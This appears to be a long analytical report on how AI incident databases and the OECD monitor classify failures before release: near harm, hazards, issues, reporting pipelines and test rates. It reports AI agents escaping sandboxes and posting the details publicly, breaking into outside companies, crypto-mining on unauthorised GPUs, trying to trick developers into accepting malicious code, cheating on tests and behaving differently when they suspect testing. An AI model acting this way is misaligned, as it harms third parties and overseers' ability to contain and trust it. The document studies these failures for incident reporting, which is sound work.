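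The NRC can also measure every event against one outcome, core damage. The OECD's four harms range from a death to a breach of copyright, so a 1 in 1,000 chance is much more serious for some than for others. The NRC's probabilities draw on decades of reports about similar pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no comparable shared record of how often sandboxes and monitors fail, and a failure rate measured with last year's agent may be a poor guide to this year's. An agent under test might also look for ways around its safeguards, which pumps and valves do not do.

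Rough estimates may still be good enough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists the adaptability and inscrutability of AI systems among the obstacles to using nuclear methods, and proposes sorting risks into bands rather than giving exact probabilities. The NRC's thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, so a method that could reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000 would separate many cases. Such a method would be most realistic for contained tests, where the developer knows which barriers are in place and can attack them to see how often they fail. It would be least realistic for predicting what a released agent might do in a stranger's computer system.

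Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. When discussing the severity of incidents, Perset and colleagues noted that terms without numbers risk being vague and subjective, while the choice of a numerical threshold can be arbitrary. For plausibility, an arbitrary number seems better, because people can criticise a published threshold and apply it to the next case. Two readers can agree on the word "plausible" and still have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of fifty.

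### Whether anyone can count hazards

Hazards are also hard to count because the OECD's category is wide, covering events, near misses and general risks. The monitor labels *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) a hazard, although the entry's explanation reports no actual harm, only a model whose skills someone could misuse. Another entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), describes an experiment in which agents found ways to cheat on a research task. Its explanation lists "loss of trust in AI safety measures" as a possible harm, which does not clearly match any of the OECD's four harms.

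An agent escaping from a sandbox would add one to the same total. A rise in the number of hazards could therefore mean that AI systems had become more dangerous, that developers had tested more, or that companies had issued more warnings. General risks also have no natural count, since "AI could help hackers" might be one hazard or one for every model on the market. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* largely avoids this problem by tracking the share of media coverage that each of 14 themes receives, but these shares measure journalists' attention, not how often incidents or hazards occur.

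Defenders of the definition can reply that it was never meant to produce a statistic. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, so a regulator could count only events in which a developer's own barrier failed and leave general risks to its policy staff. That reply works for a single regulator but is weaker for international comparison, which was one of the reasons for having a common definition. If one country counts contained experiments and another counts only escapes, their totals will not be comparable even though both use the OECD definition.

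A count can mislead even when the category is well defined. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC therefore publishes an index of total risk alongside the number of events. It can calculate this index because each precursor has at least a rough probability, which OECD hazards lack. Marking each hazard as an event, a standing condition or a general risk would be much easier than estimating its probability, and would at least allow a press release and an escaped agent to be counted separately.

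## Near harm and issues in the AI Incident Database

The OECD treats every near miss as a hazard, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) treats some as incidents and files most other warnings as *issues*, a separate and less detailed category. Whether a harmless failure is classed as an incident or an issue depends largely on what prevented the harm.

Version 2 of the database's editorial guide (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026), the current version, defines an *AI incident* as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system.

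### The five-question test

An editor who receives a news article, court filing or company report asks five questions about it:

1. Does it describe a specific event or a traceable series of events, and not just a trend or a general risk?
2. Does it establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the AI system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, to an identifiable person, organisation, property interest or social system, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
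5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

None of these questions concerns whether the system is on sale, so failures in training and testing are eligible, and many easily pass the first three. For the third, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An agent's escape from a sandbox clearly passes, because the agent caused it. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary access controls, the leak is outside the database's scope, since no AI component caused it.

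The fourth question excludes far more. Harm is defined broadly and includes financial loss, damage to intangible property and injury to reputation, and the victim can be an organisation. But most failures in training harm nobody, so they become incidents only if they count as near harm.

### The near-harm rule

Near harm occurs when an AI system helps create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, but an external factor prevents it. Atherton and McGregor add that the factor must come from outside the system, so a "built-in safeguard functioning as designed" does not normally count. The word "readily" sounds more demanding than the OECD's "plausibly".

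They illustrate the rule with two robots. One behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is near harm. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, which usually does not count as near harm. The two robots may have moved in the same way, with people standing equally close. In another of their examples, a victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money when a bank employee intervenes. This is near harm if a source documents the chain of events and the intervention.

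*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes near harm more loosely, as behaviour that would have caused harm if not for "other environmental factors". Its example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the database lists as Incident 8. When a car runs a red light and hits nobody, it is usually because nobody happened to be in the way.

Atherton and McGregor do not explain why a working safeguard should disqualify an event, but the likely reason is that such events are too common. Whenever a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or a delivery robot brakes for a child, a safeguard has interrupted something that could have ended in harm, so a database that included these events would consist mostly of cases where safeguards worked.

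Other definitions omit this condition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts every near miss as an incident. CSET developed the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) partly by annotating AIID incidents. It defines a near miss as an event with "an imminent potential for harm", whatever prevented the harm. A robot that stops itself a centimetre from someone's head is a near miss under this definition, but the AIID would usually not count it as near harm. Requiring imminence would also exclude most routine refusals and gentle braking, so the external-factor rule is not the only way to limit how many events are counted.

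The rule makes the AI Incident Database more likely to record cases where an AI agent fails to stop itself in time than cases where it succeeds. The database's *AI agent systems* page lists a 2026 test in which an Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets, broke into a real company's application, and stopped after recognising that the company was real. This counts as an incident because the model had already broken in. If it had recognised the company one step earlier, the event would have resembled the robot that shuts itself down, and probably would not have qualified. In another test on the same page, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real. Anyone who wants to know how often models stop in time needs records of both outcomes.

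### Failures that stay inside testing

Atherton and McGregor also list several kinds of material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection. Two of them cover much of what happens before release:

- benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use;
- proof-of-concept security demonstrations that led to no harm through exploitation and no credible near harm to outsiders.

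Under the guide, for example, if an AI tool invents a court case and a lawyer notices it in a private draft, this is normally a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the document with a court, it is an incident. The tool makes the same mistake in both cases, so the classification depends on how the lawyer uses the output. A failure in testing is like the error in the draft.

Atherton and McGregor call these exclusions presumptions rather than absolute prohibitions, and a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm can still qualify. The exclusions therefore add little to the five questions. A test failure that endangers nobody would fail the fourth question anyway, and one that hurts somebody overcomes the presumption. The exclusions mainly give editors a default assumption when a source is vague.

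In *Incident 1613* (2026), the AI Incident Database did classify a model's behavior during a test as an incident. Anthropic told an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model to get around the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. The editor's note limits the incident to the posting and excludes the escape and the message, both of which Anthropic had requested.

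The harm here was slight. The websites were hard to find, and the editor's note excludes any later misuse that the evidence does not establish. The record lists Anthropic among the harmed parties, along with "information security" and "cybersecurity". So a fairly small consequence can be enough to count as an incident if it occurs outside the test. The sandbox breach is arguably more useful for other developers to know about, but the record includes it only as background to the incident.

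### The six cases

Applied to the six test cases, the rules give these results:

| Case | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated robot breaks simulated vases | Not an incident; an issue only if a source describes a wider risk | The error stays inside testing and affects nobody |
| 2. Laboratory robot breaks its gripper | Probably not an incident | Property damage counts as harm, but a part broken in a planned experiment is close to ordinary friction |
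| 3. Agent uses its developer's computers for its own purpose | Probably an incident, if a source documents a real loss or unauthorised access | An organisation can be the harmed party, even if it built the system |
| 4. Agent tries to leave its sandbox, which holds | Issue | The sandbox is a built-in safeguard that worked |
| 5. Agent gets out and an outside company blocks it | Incident, if harm to a real target was close | The outside company's security is independent of the system |
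| 6. Agent gets into a third party's systems | Incident | Harm has reached an outsider |

In case 3, the AI Incident Database is clearer than the OECD's definition about whether losses to the developer count. Its Incident 1803 is a test in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal OpenAI server used for chip design, and it names OpenAI as the affected party. ROME's cryptocurrency mining should qualify on similar grounds, since Alibaba lost computing time that nobody had authorised the agent to use. The gripper was also the developer's property, which makes it harder to exclude in principle, but the laboratory expected to break it, so the breakage hardly matters.

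Case 4 is not near harm because the sandbox worked as designed, so no external factor prevented the harm. There may also have been nobody to harm, particularly if the sandbox held only fake targets. Atherton and McGregor say a blocked exploit can be near harm only if "a real target" entered a chain of events in which harm was credible.

The result could change if only luck prevented an escape from the sandbox. Suppose the agent finds a real hole in the sandbox and is about to use it against a real company when an unrelated power cut ends the run. This could be near harm, because the power cut is independent of the agent and nobody designed it as a safeguard. The classification is less clear if the agent fails because of a bug in its own attack code. The general rule requires something independent of the system, which the agent's own bug is not. But the guidance on exploits also accepts a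 "failed step" as a reason that harm did not follow. That guidance makes most sense when a human attacker makes the mistake. When the AI system is itself the attacker, the two passages conflict.

Case 5 is a stronger candidate for near harm because the outside company plays the same role as the bank employee in the voice-cloning example. Its security is built into its own network and is separate from the AI system. Whether the case qualifies still depends on how far the agent got. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating "every blocked probe" as near harm, so an agent might not qualify if a firewall blocked its first connection, but probably would if it had logged in with a stolen password before the company cut it off.

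Case 6 counts as an incident without a near-harm rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed.

### Whether a monitoring team is external

The near-harm rule depends on where the AI system ends, and Atherton and McGregor draw that boundary widely. An AI system can include sensors, rules, mechanical parts, "human operators, and organizational workflows". This wide boundary is useful for judging causation, because a chatbot with permission to change customers' login details can do damage that the model alone could not. But if operators are part of the system, a worker who cuts the power to a robot may be part of it too, and in that case the guide's own example of near harm does not meet its rule.

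The example works if "nearby worker" means someone who merely happened to be there. A person employed to watch the robot with a hand on the switch would then be part of the system. But in supervised tests, this reading excludes failures that the supervisor catches. If the operator of Uber's test car had looked up in time and braked for Elaine Herzberg, the event would not have been near harm, because a built-in safeguard would have worked as designed, even though Uber's software would have failed in exactly the same way.

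A developer's monitoring team and firewall raise the same question. There are at least two places to draw the line: around the whole organisation running the system, or around the safeguards it set up for that particular system or test.

| What stops the agent | Line around the organisation | Line around the safeguards for the test |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox's own network rules | Internal | Internal |
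| A team assigned to monitor the test | Internal | Internal |
| The organisation's general firewall | Internal | External |
| An accountant who queries an odd computing bill | Internal | External |
| Another company's security staff | External | External |

The line around the organisation is easier to apply, but it would exclude the worker who cuts the power if the robot's owner employs them, as a factory normally would. The line around the test's own safeguards, which puts a monitoring team inside the system and a general firewall outside, better fits the words "built-in" and "as designed".

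ROME shows how much can depend on this. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* identifies the firewall that raised the alarm as Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a general security service and not a monitor for AI agents. The mining had already cost Alibaba money, so it counts as harm without a near-harm rule. The agent also opened a tunnel to an outside computer, which could have let an intruder in. If the firewall's alerts led Alibaba to close the tunnel before anyone used it, the tunnel was near harm under the second line but not under the first. If Alibaba had assigned a team to watch the agent's connections, and that team had closed the tunnel at the same moment, it would not have been near harm under either line.

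A developer that monitors its tests carefully would therefore have fewer near harms than one that relies on luck. That is reasonable if near harms are meant to show where precautions were missing. It is less useful for learning about agents, because a test in which monitors stop an agent seconds before it reaches a hospital's network is classified the same way as a test in a sandbox that was never in danger.

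In practice, the editors may give less weight to who intervened than to how far the agent got. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) concerns cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Agents powered by models from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and many allegedly involved attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. According to the record, AISI detected and contained the activity, and nobody identified any real-world harm from it.

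AISI was running the tests, so its response would be internal under the first line, and probably under the second. The database still lists the event as an incident, with software developers and open-source maintainers as the harmed parties. The editors may have regarded the attempted deception as a harm in itself, or they may apply the external-factor rule less strictly once an agent has reached real people. One record is not enough to tell which. If the second explanation is right, the rule mainly affects failures that never leave the test environment, which are the least likely to qualify anyway.

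### Why the database has issues

A report that describes a danger without a qualifying event can still enter the database as an *issue*. Atherton and McGregor define an issue as a harm or near harm that someone attributes to an AI system but that has "yet to occur" or that nobody has detected.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "issue" category. Two years after its launch, the database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of submissions that described risks but no harmful event. Without a new category, the database would have had to call these submissions incidents or reject them. The paper took its model from computer security, where CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, separates a flaw in a program from an event in which the flaw exposes someone's data. People who use the program can then fix the flaw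 before it harms anyone.

McGregor and colleagues give the example of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using the technology, but none documented a mistaken identification. An editor could have argued that the system's existence already affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But removing the facial recognition might not have removed the harms of the checkpoint, so the AI system might have failed the test for causation. The reports could stay in the database as an issue while it remained unresolved whether the system had caused harm.

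They also thought that a second category might encourage disclosure. If governments begin to penalise companies for hiding incidents, a company could report an event as an issue first and settle its classification later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties. This could help with failures in training and testing, because a developer might be more willing to describe an escape attempt if it did not have to admit that it had nearly harmed someone. The AIID cannot waive penalties, though, so the incentive would work only if a regulator adopted a similar category.

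### What an issue record loses

When McGregor and colleagues announced the new category on the database's blog in December 2022, they gave three examples of reports that were not incidents. One was about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another was a general warning about deepfakes in online relationships. The third described research in which small changes to street signs fooled machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

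A contained escape attempt does not fit well among these. The agent really did try to get out, on a particular date and by a particular method. Only the harm is missing. ("Yet to occur" is also an odd description of harm that the sandbox has already prevented.)

The database also stores much less about an issue than about an incident. Each incident has its own record, with a date, a developer, a deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. Editors can add later reports, the company's response, and *variants*, which are further events with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. An issue is a report without such a record. A researcher who wanted every contained escape attempt by one company's agents would have to search the text of the reports and work out which ones described the same event. If the same agent made the same attempt in ten tests,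 the other nine could not be variants of the first, because a variant must resemble a known incident and the first attempt would be only an issue.

Evidence about causes also comes from particular events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's written reasoning can help investigators find out why it failed. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small checks that show whether code works. That evaluation and a general warning that agents might cheat would both normally be issues, but only the evaluation has a log that an investigator can ask for.

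Filing such an event as an issue is still much better than rejecting it, since readers can find the report and search issues alongside incidents. *Lessons for Editors* describes issues as often being "incidents waiting to happen", which fits many test failures. In 2024 the paper set out a plan to harmonise the database's issues with the OECD's hazards. The 2026 guide still uses "issue", and renaming them would not align the two categories, because the AIID would still count near harms as incidents. Hoffmann and Frase are closer to the OECD here, since they treat near misses as a subset of issues. Harmonising the categories would do little for contained failures anyway, because the OECD's hazards, like the AIID's issues, mix actual events with general risks.

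### Where to set the threshold

Atherton and McGregor argue that counting only severe injuries would omit events such as unjustified account suspensions and narrowly avoided collisions, while counting every software defect would fill the database with events that mattered to nobody. They therefore say editors should ask whether an event had a documented adverse consequence "that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction".

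Editors' time is another reason to be selective. McGregor and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that every incident takes time to index and creates more work for the people who investigate and classify it. By autumn 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800, and Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the guide, was the only editor named on Incidents 1604, 1613 and 1633. An archive with so few people cannot record the routine failures of reinforcement learning.

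A serious escape attempt is less severe than a serious injury but more severe than a trivial defect. Aviation reporting, on which the database is modeled, counts a small cockpit fire as an incident even if the crew quickly puts it out. The crew is a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, and under the AIID's near-harm rule, an AI event stopped by such a safeguard would usually not qualify. The US nuclear regulator likewise counted the 1985 shutdown at Davis-Besse as a significant precursor, although the plant's own crew restored the cooling water. In both fields, whether an event counts depends on how much it raised the risk of an accident, regardless of who lowered the risk again.

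Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, which can require companies to report, the AIID depends on public sources. If it admitted contained failures, it would receive only the ones that developers chose to publish, and the most open companies would appear to have the worst record. This is a good reason not to use such entries to rank companies on safety, and Atherton and McGregor already warn researchers against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates. It is a weaker reason to exclude them, because other developers can learn from a published escape attempt even if similar ones remain secret.

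The external-factor rule is therefore too strict for a database meant to prevent repeat incidents. The editors could keep it for routine cases, such as a chatbot's refusals, and make an exception when an agent gets past at least one barrier before another stops it. An escape attempt that the sandbox blocked would still be classed as an issue, but an agent that broke out of the sandbox and needed only a password to reach a real company's data could be classed as an incident, even if the developer's own monitoring team stopped it.

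## How events reach the records, and where other failures are reported

An event can fit a definition and still be missing from the records because nobody outside the developer has heard of it. The OECD's monitor collects events from news articles, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) from public documents. If a developer notices a failure, fixes it and tells nobody, neither will have an entry for it.

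### How the OECD monitor finds events

The monitor (AIM) gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD, AIM has handled events in five steps since November 2024:

1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
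2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article in the event from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If an event started out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
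4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. AIM compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model decides whether they belong together.

An OECD summary table gives a figure of around 10 incidents or hazards a day, out of about 1,000 AI events, but a note below the table gives an average of 30 a day. The OECD does not explain the difference. On either figure, fewer than one in thirty AI events becomes an entry.

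A failure that no news outlet reports cannot pass the first step, even if the developer has published it. Alibaba's technical report on ROME came out in 2025, but the monitor's entry dates from 2026, after journalists had reported the story. The tags can also exclude events. If an agent under test breaks into a company and the press covers it as ordinary hacking, Event Registry may not tag the story as AI.

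The vote in step 3 gives each article equal weight, regardless of how good its evidence is. If one detailed article reports that a test agent damaged a company's files, and two short ones only discuss what such agents might do one day, AIM would list the event as a hazard.

AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days after Event Registry first registers it. The four days start with the news coverage, so a failure that stays secret for a year can still be recorded normally. The limit is a problem when facts come out slowly after the first reports. A company may need weeks to work out that an intruder was somebody else's test agent, and the OECD warns that articles published after the limit will probably be recorded as a separate event.

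One advantage of relying on the press is that developers don't write their own entries. The OECD describes the events in AIM as probably only a subset of those worldwide, and as a starting point for building evidence.

### The OECD's reporting form

Perset and colleagues planned a second way for events to enter AIM, a 29-item form that anyone could submit. The same plan appears in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article for general readers. But in December 2026 the OECD still described the submission process as under development, so contained failures cannot yet enter AIM through the form.

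If submissions do open, the form would accept such failures, though awkwardly. A developer whose sandbox had stopped an escape attempt (case 4) could fill in the seven mandatory items like this:

| Mandatory item | Possible answer for case 4 |
|---|---|
| Title | Agent tried to leave its sandbox during a test |
| Description | What the agent tried and what stopped it |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause |
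| Submitter | Works for the organisation that developed the system |
| Supporting material | Logs or a test report |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | A harm that might have followed, or "other" |

The severity question works well because its options include "hazard" and "serious hazard". But the harm question offers only seven kinds of harm and "other", with no option for "none". A developer reporting a failure that caused no harm would have to name one anyway, and a careless reader of the data might later count it as real.

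The form makes the date, the name of the system and the organisation that built it optional, so a complete report could describe an escape attempt without revealing when it happened or whose agent it was. That might encourage a nervous company to report, but it would also make it hard to tell whether three reports describe three escape attempts or one. The form also has an optional space for steps to reproduce the event, which would be especially useful for tests, because a tester can often run the same scenario again.

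None of the 29 items covers the stage of the system's life at which the event happened. Perset and colleagues started from 88 candidate items in four existing schemes (the AIID, AIM, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, and its product recall portal). They kept the 10 items that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others that they considered essential. A recall portal has little need for an item about events before release. One group of candidates covered whether a model could keep changing before or after deployment, but the final form has no such item.

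Without that question, a researcher looking for training failures would have to read every description. Filtering by the business function "research and development" would not isolate them, because that category also covers finished AI tools, such as one that a drug company uses in its laboratory. Adding one item with four answers (training, testing, internal use, after release) would solve this. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting sites to adjust the form, so a national authority could add the item without waiting for the OECD.

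### Who is in a position to report

The AIID depends less on newspapers than AIM does. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. They accept a first-hand social media post if nothing better exists. Editors can therefore start a record without press coverage, using a research paper or a *system card*, the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes alongside the model.

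An event can enter the database only if somebody publishes a document about it. Atherton and McGregor write that coverage depends on, among other things, language, press freedom, institutions' willingness to disclose, and how much work the editors can handle. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. Harms "occurring inside private organizations" may be underrepresented, and nearly all training and most testing takes place inside such organizations. They add that a lack of records does not mean a lack of incidents.

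Outside researchers describe similar biases. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) writes that the database reflects the habits of the media and over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write that news-based databases in general favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow, diffuse harms.

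For failures before release, a more basic problem is who knows about them:

| Case | Who knows at first | Likeliest public trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated robot breaks simulated vases | The developer | A learning curve in a research paper |
| 2. Laboratory robot breaks its gripper | The developer | A passing remark in a paper, if anything |
| 3. Agent uses its developer's computers for its own purpose | The developer, once it notices | A technical report, if the developer chooses to mention it |
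| 4. Agent tries to leave its sandbox, which holds | The developer or an outside tester | A percentage in a system card |
| 5. Agent gets out and an outside company blocks it | Also the outside company, which may not realise that the intruder was an AI agent | A statement by either of them |
| 6. Agent gets into a third party's systems | Also the victim | News coverage |

Outsiders learn about the first four cases only if the people responsible for the failure disclose them. In the last two, someone else has evidence and perhaps a reason to complain. The records would therefore contain mostly failures that reached outsiders, even if editors stopped considering harm. Changing the definitions would help only with failures that developers already publish, unless they also published more. Developers keep internal records of incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that outsiders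 have no access to them.

Companies rarely volunteer this kind of information, even when an AI system has done harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They collected 9,001 incidents up to September 2026 from the AIID, AIM and a third public database, AIAAIC. For 1,901 of them, the company that provided or deployed the AI system had made filings both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of these 1,901 incidents.

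Companies did better at warning about types of risk in their filings. Of the incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, 67% involved a type of risk that the company's filings disclosed. But these warnings can be very general. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI agents might make errors or be attacked, without describing a case in which this had happened.

The law partly explains this. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an escape attempt that a sandbox stopped will seldom qualify. The study probably also overstates how readily companies would disclose contained failures, because Allmendinger and colleagues left out AIM's hazards and kept only events with actual harm. Those events were already in a public database, so the companies had little secrecy left to protect. A contained failure harms nobody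 and is usually still secret, so a company has even less reason to mention it.

### How many recorded incidents came before release

Going by the best available figures, about 2% of the AIID's incidents happened before release. These figures come from a tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, that uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, 1,600 of them as of November 2026. The initiative's timeline shows that "pre-deployment" incidents made up no more than a few percent of the total in any year.

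Raw counts are available for a smaller set, the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered in July 2026. Of these, 958 were post-deployment, 22 (2.2%) were pre-deployment and 8 were neither.

The label is unreliable in both directions. The page takes deployment to mean use by end users, not only by developers, so the "Post-deployment" label on the Uber crash is wrong. If the model made the same mistake in 2% of the 958 post-deployment cases, correcting it would move about 19 incidents to the pre-deployment group, raising that total from 22 to about 41.

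However, the definition of "pre-deployment" concerns when a risk arises, and its example is a weakness that coding errors leave in a model. A coding mistake made before release could therefore count as pre-deployment even if it harmed no one until after release. Some of the 22 may be cases like this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article on this has not yet been published. The Initiative advises treating patterns in the data as indicative.

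CSET asked one question about whether the system had been deployed or sold to users and four about whether the event was a test, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. The four distinguish tests by developers from tests by users, and controlled conditions from operational ones. Unlike a single timing label, these answers could separate Uber's drives on public roads from an experiment in a sandbox.

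The answers are hard to use. The page shows them as charts, not as a table of counts. CSET had classified only 214 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and Hoffmann notes that the original sample was not random. The instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* also contain what looks like a copying error. On the question about developers' tests in operational conditions, which should identify events like the Uber crash, annotators are told to answer "yes" if the conditions were controlled and also "no" if they were controlled. CSET's data therefore gives no dependable figure for the share of incidents that came from tests.

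CSET was looking for harm, and it used these questions partly to judge whether an event happened where harm could be expected. Its analysis follows a "chain of harm", which Hoffmann describes as starting with the deployment of an AI system, so a training failure happens before the chain begins. Hoffmann later classified a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, but Hoffmann did not sort the sample by stage of development.

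Counting tests would not give the number of pre-release failures, because people also test systems that are already released. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 12 full matches for 2025, and three were reports of safety tests, presumably of chatbots that the public could already use.

AIM does not record the stage, so no count by stage exists. It does separate incidents from hazards. Mengesha and colleagues give totals of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for spring 2026, so hazards made up about 37% of the 14,530 entries. Contained failures would be among these hazards, but nobody has published a separate count of them.

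### Papers, example lists and system cards

Most of what outsiders can read about pre-release failures comes from documents that researchers and developers wrote for other purposes. Research papers are the oldest of these sources. A good paper describes the task, the reward and the training method, so another team can often work out why an agent misbehaved, which is rarely possible from a news story. But researchers publish selectively. They may devote a paper to a strange failure with a neat explanation but mention a dull one only briefly or leave it out, even if it wasted a month of work.

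Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has collected some of the strange failures since 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a public list that accepts suggestions from readers. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race. Such entries describe what the designers wanted, what they rewarded and what the system did.

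The boat harmed nobody and threatened only a score in a game, so it would be unlikely to count as an incident for the OECD or the AIID. For someone designing a reward, though, it is more useful than many real incidents, because the mistake is easy to see and avoid. The list can't show how common such failures are, because people submit examples that are surprising or funny, and nobody knows how many training runs had no such failure.

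System cards are more systematic, because the developer runs a planned set of tests and publishes results whether or not they are surprising. They are also the source most likely to cover a model before outsiders can use it. Their weakness is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Readers can compare a company's new model with its previous one if the company kept the test the same.

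Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably due to chance. If each scenario were an independent trial, Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model for a gap that small to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

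Outside testers can compare companies with one another. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

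When every model is tested on the same scenarios, developers cannot choose easy tests. However, outside testers usually get a model only once it is on sale, so a tracker like this mainly records test failures after release. Its results also cannot be combined with a developer's own figures. Anthropic's 3.1% counts the use of outside credentials or files, while Gray Swan's 4.1% counts cheating, so the two figures do not show that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved than Fable 5.2.

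### Why a failure rate is not an incident

An incident happens on a particular date and affects somebody, whereas a rate describes how a version of a model tends to behave under certain conditions. Anthropic's 39% must come from individual runs, each with a date and a particular file or password, but those details can't be recovered from the percentage. If the testers planted the passwords themselves, the runs may have affected nobody.

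The AIID therefore cannot record such a figure as an incident. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual events, Atherton and McGregor class it as an issue. The OECD's definition is more flexible because a hazard can be a "circumstance", and a model's tendency to misuse passwords might well be one. But then Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would each count as one hazard, and the count would not show the twelvefold improvement between them, which is the test's most useful result.

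Recording every violation separately would be worse. Suppose Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios with Mythos 5 and 10,000 with Mythos 5.2 (both numbers are invented). The database would list 390 violations by the older model and 310 by the newer one, and a reader might think little had changed, even though the violation rate had fallen from 39% to 3.1%. Testers use rates because they account for the amount of testing.

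Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count from an incident database mixes together how readily people report events, how widely people use the systems and how often each use causes harm. They propose asking "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is who or what is at risk, O is what exposes them to the danger, R is the event to count and T is the period. Testers set S and O in advance and catch nearly every event, so they can measure a rate that no news-based database could.

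But the test's conditions are artificial, and its result is a rate for one version of a model, not a count of events in a year. Predicting real events from Anthropic's 3.1% would require knowing how often users put the model in a similar position, with a weak sandbox and useful passwords within reach. If that happened 1,000 times a day and the model behaved as it did in the test, there would be about 31 violations a day. If it happened once a month, there would be one every two or three years. The model may also behave differently outside the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

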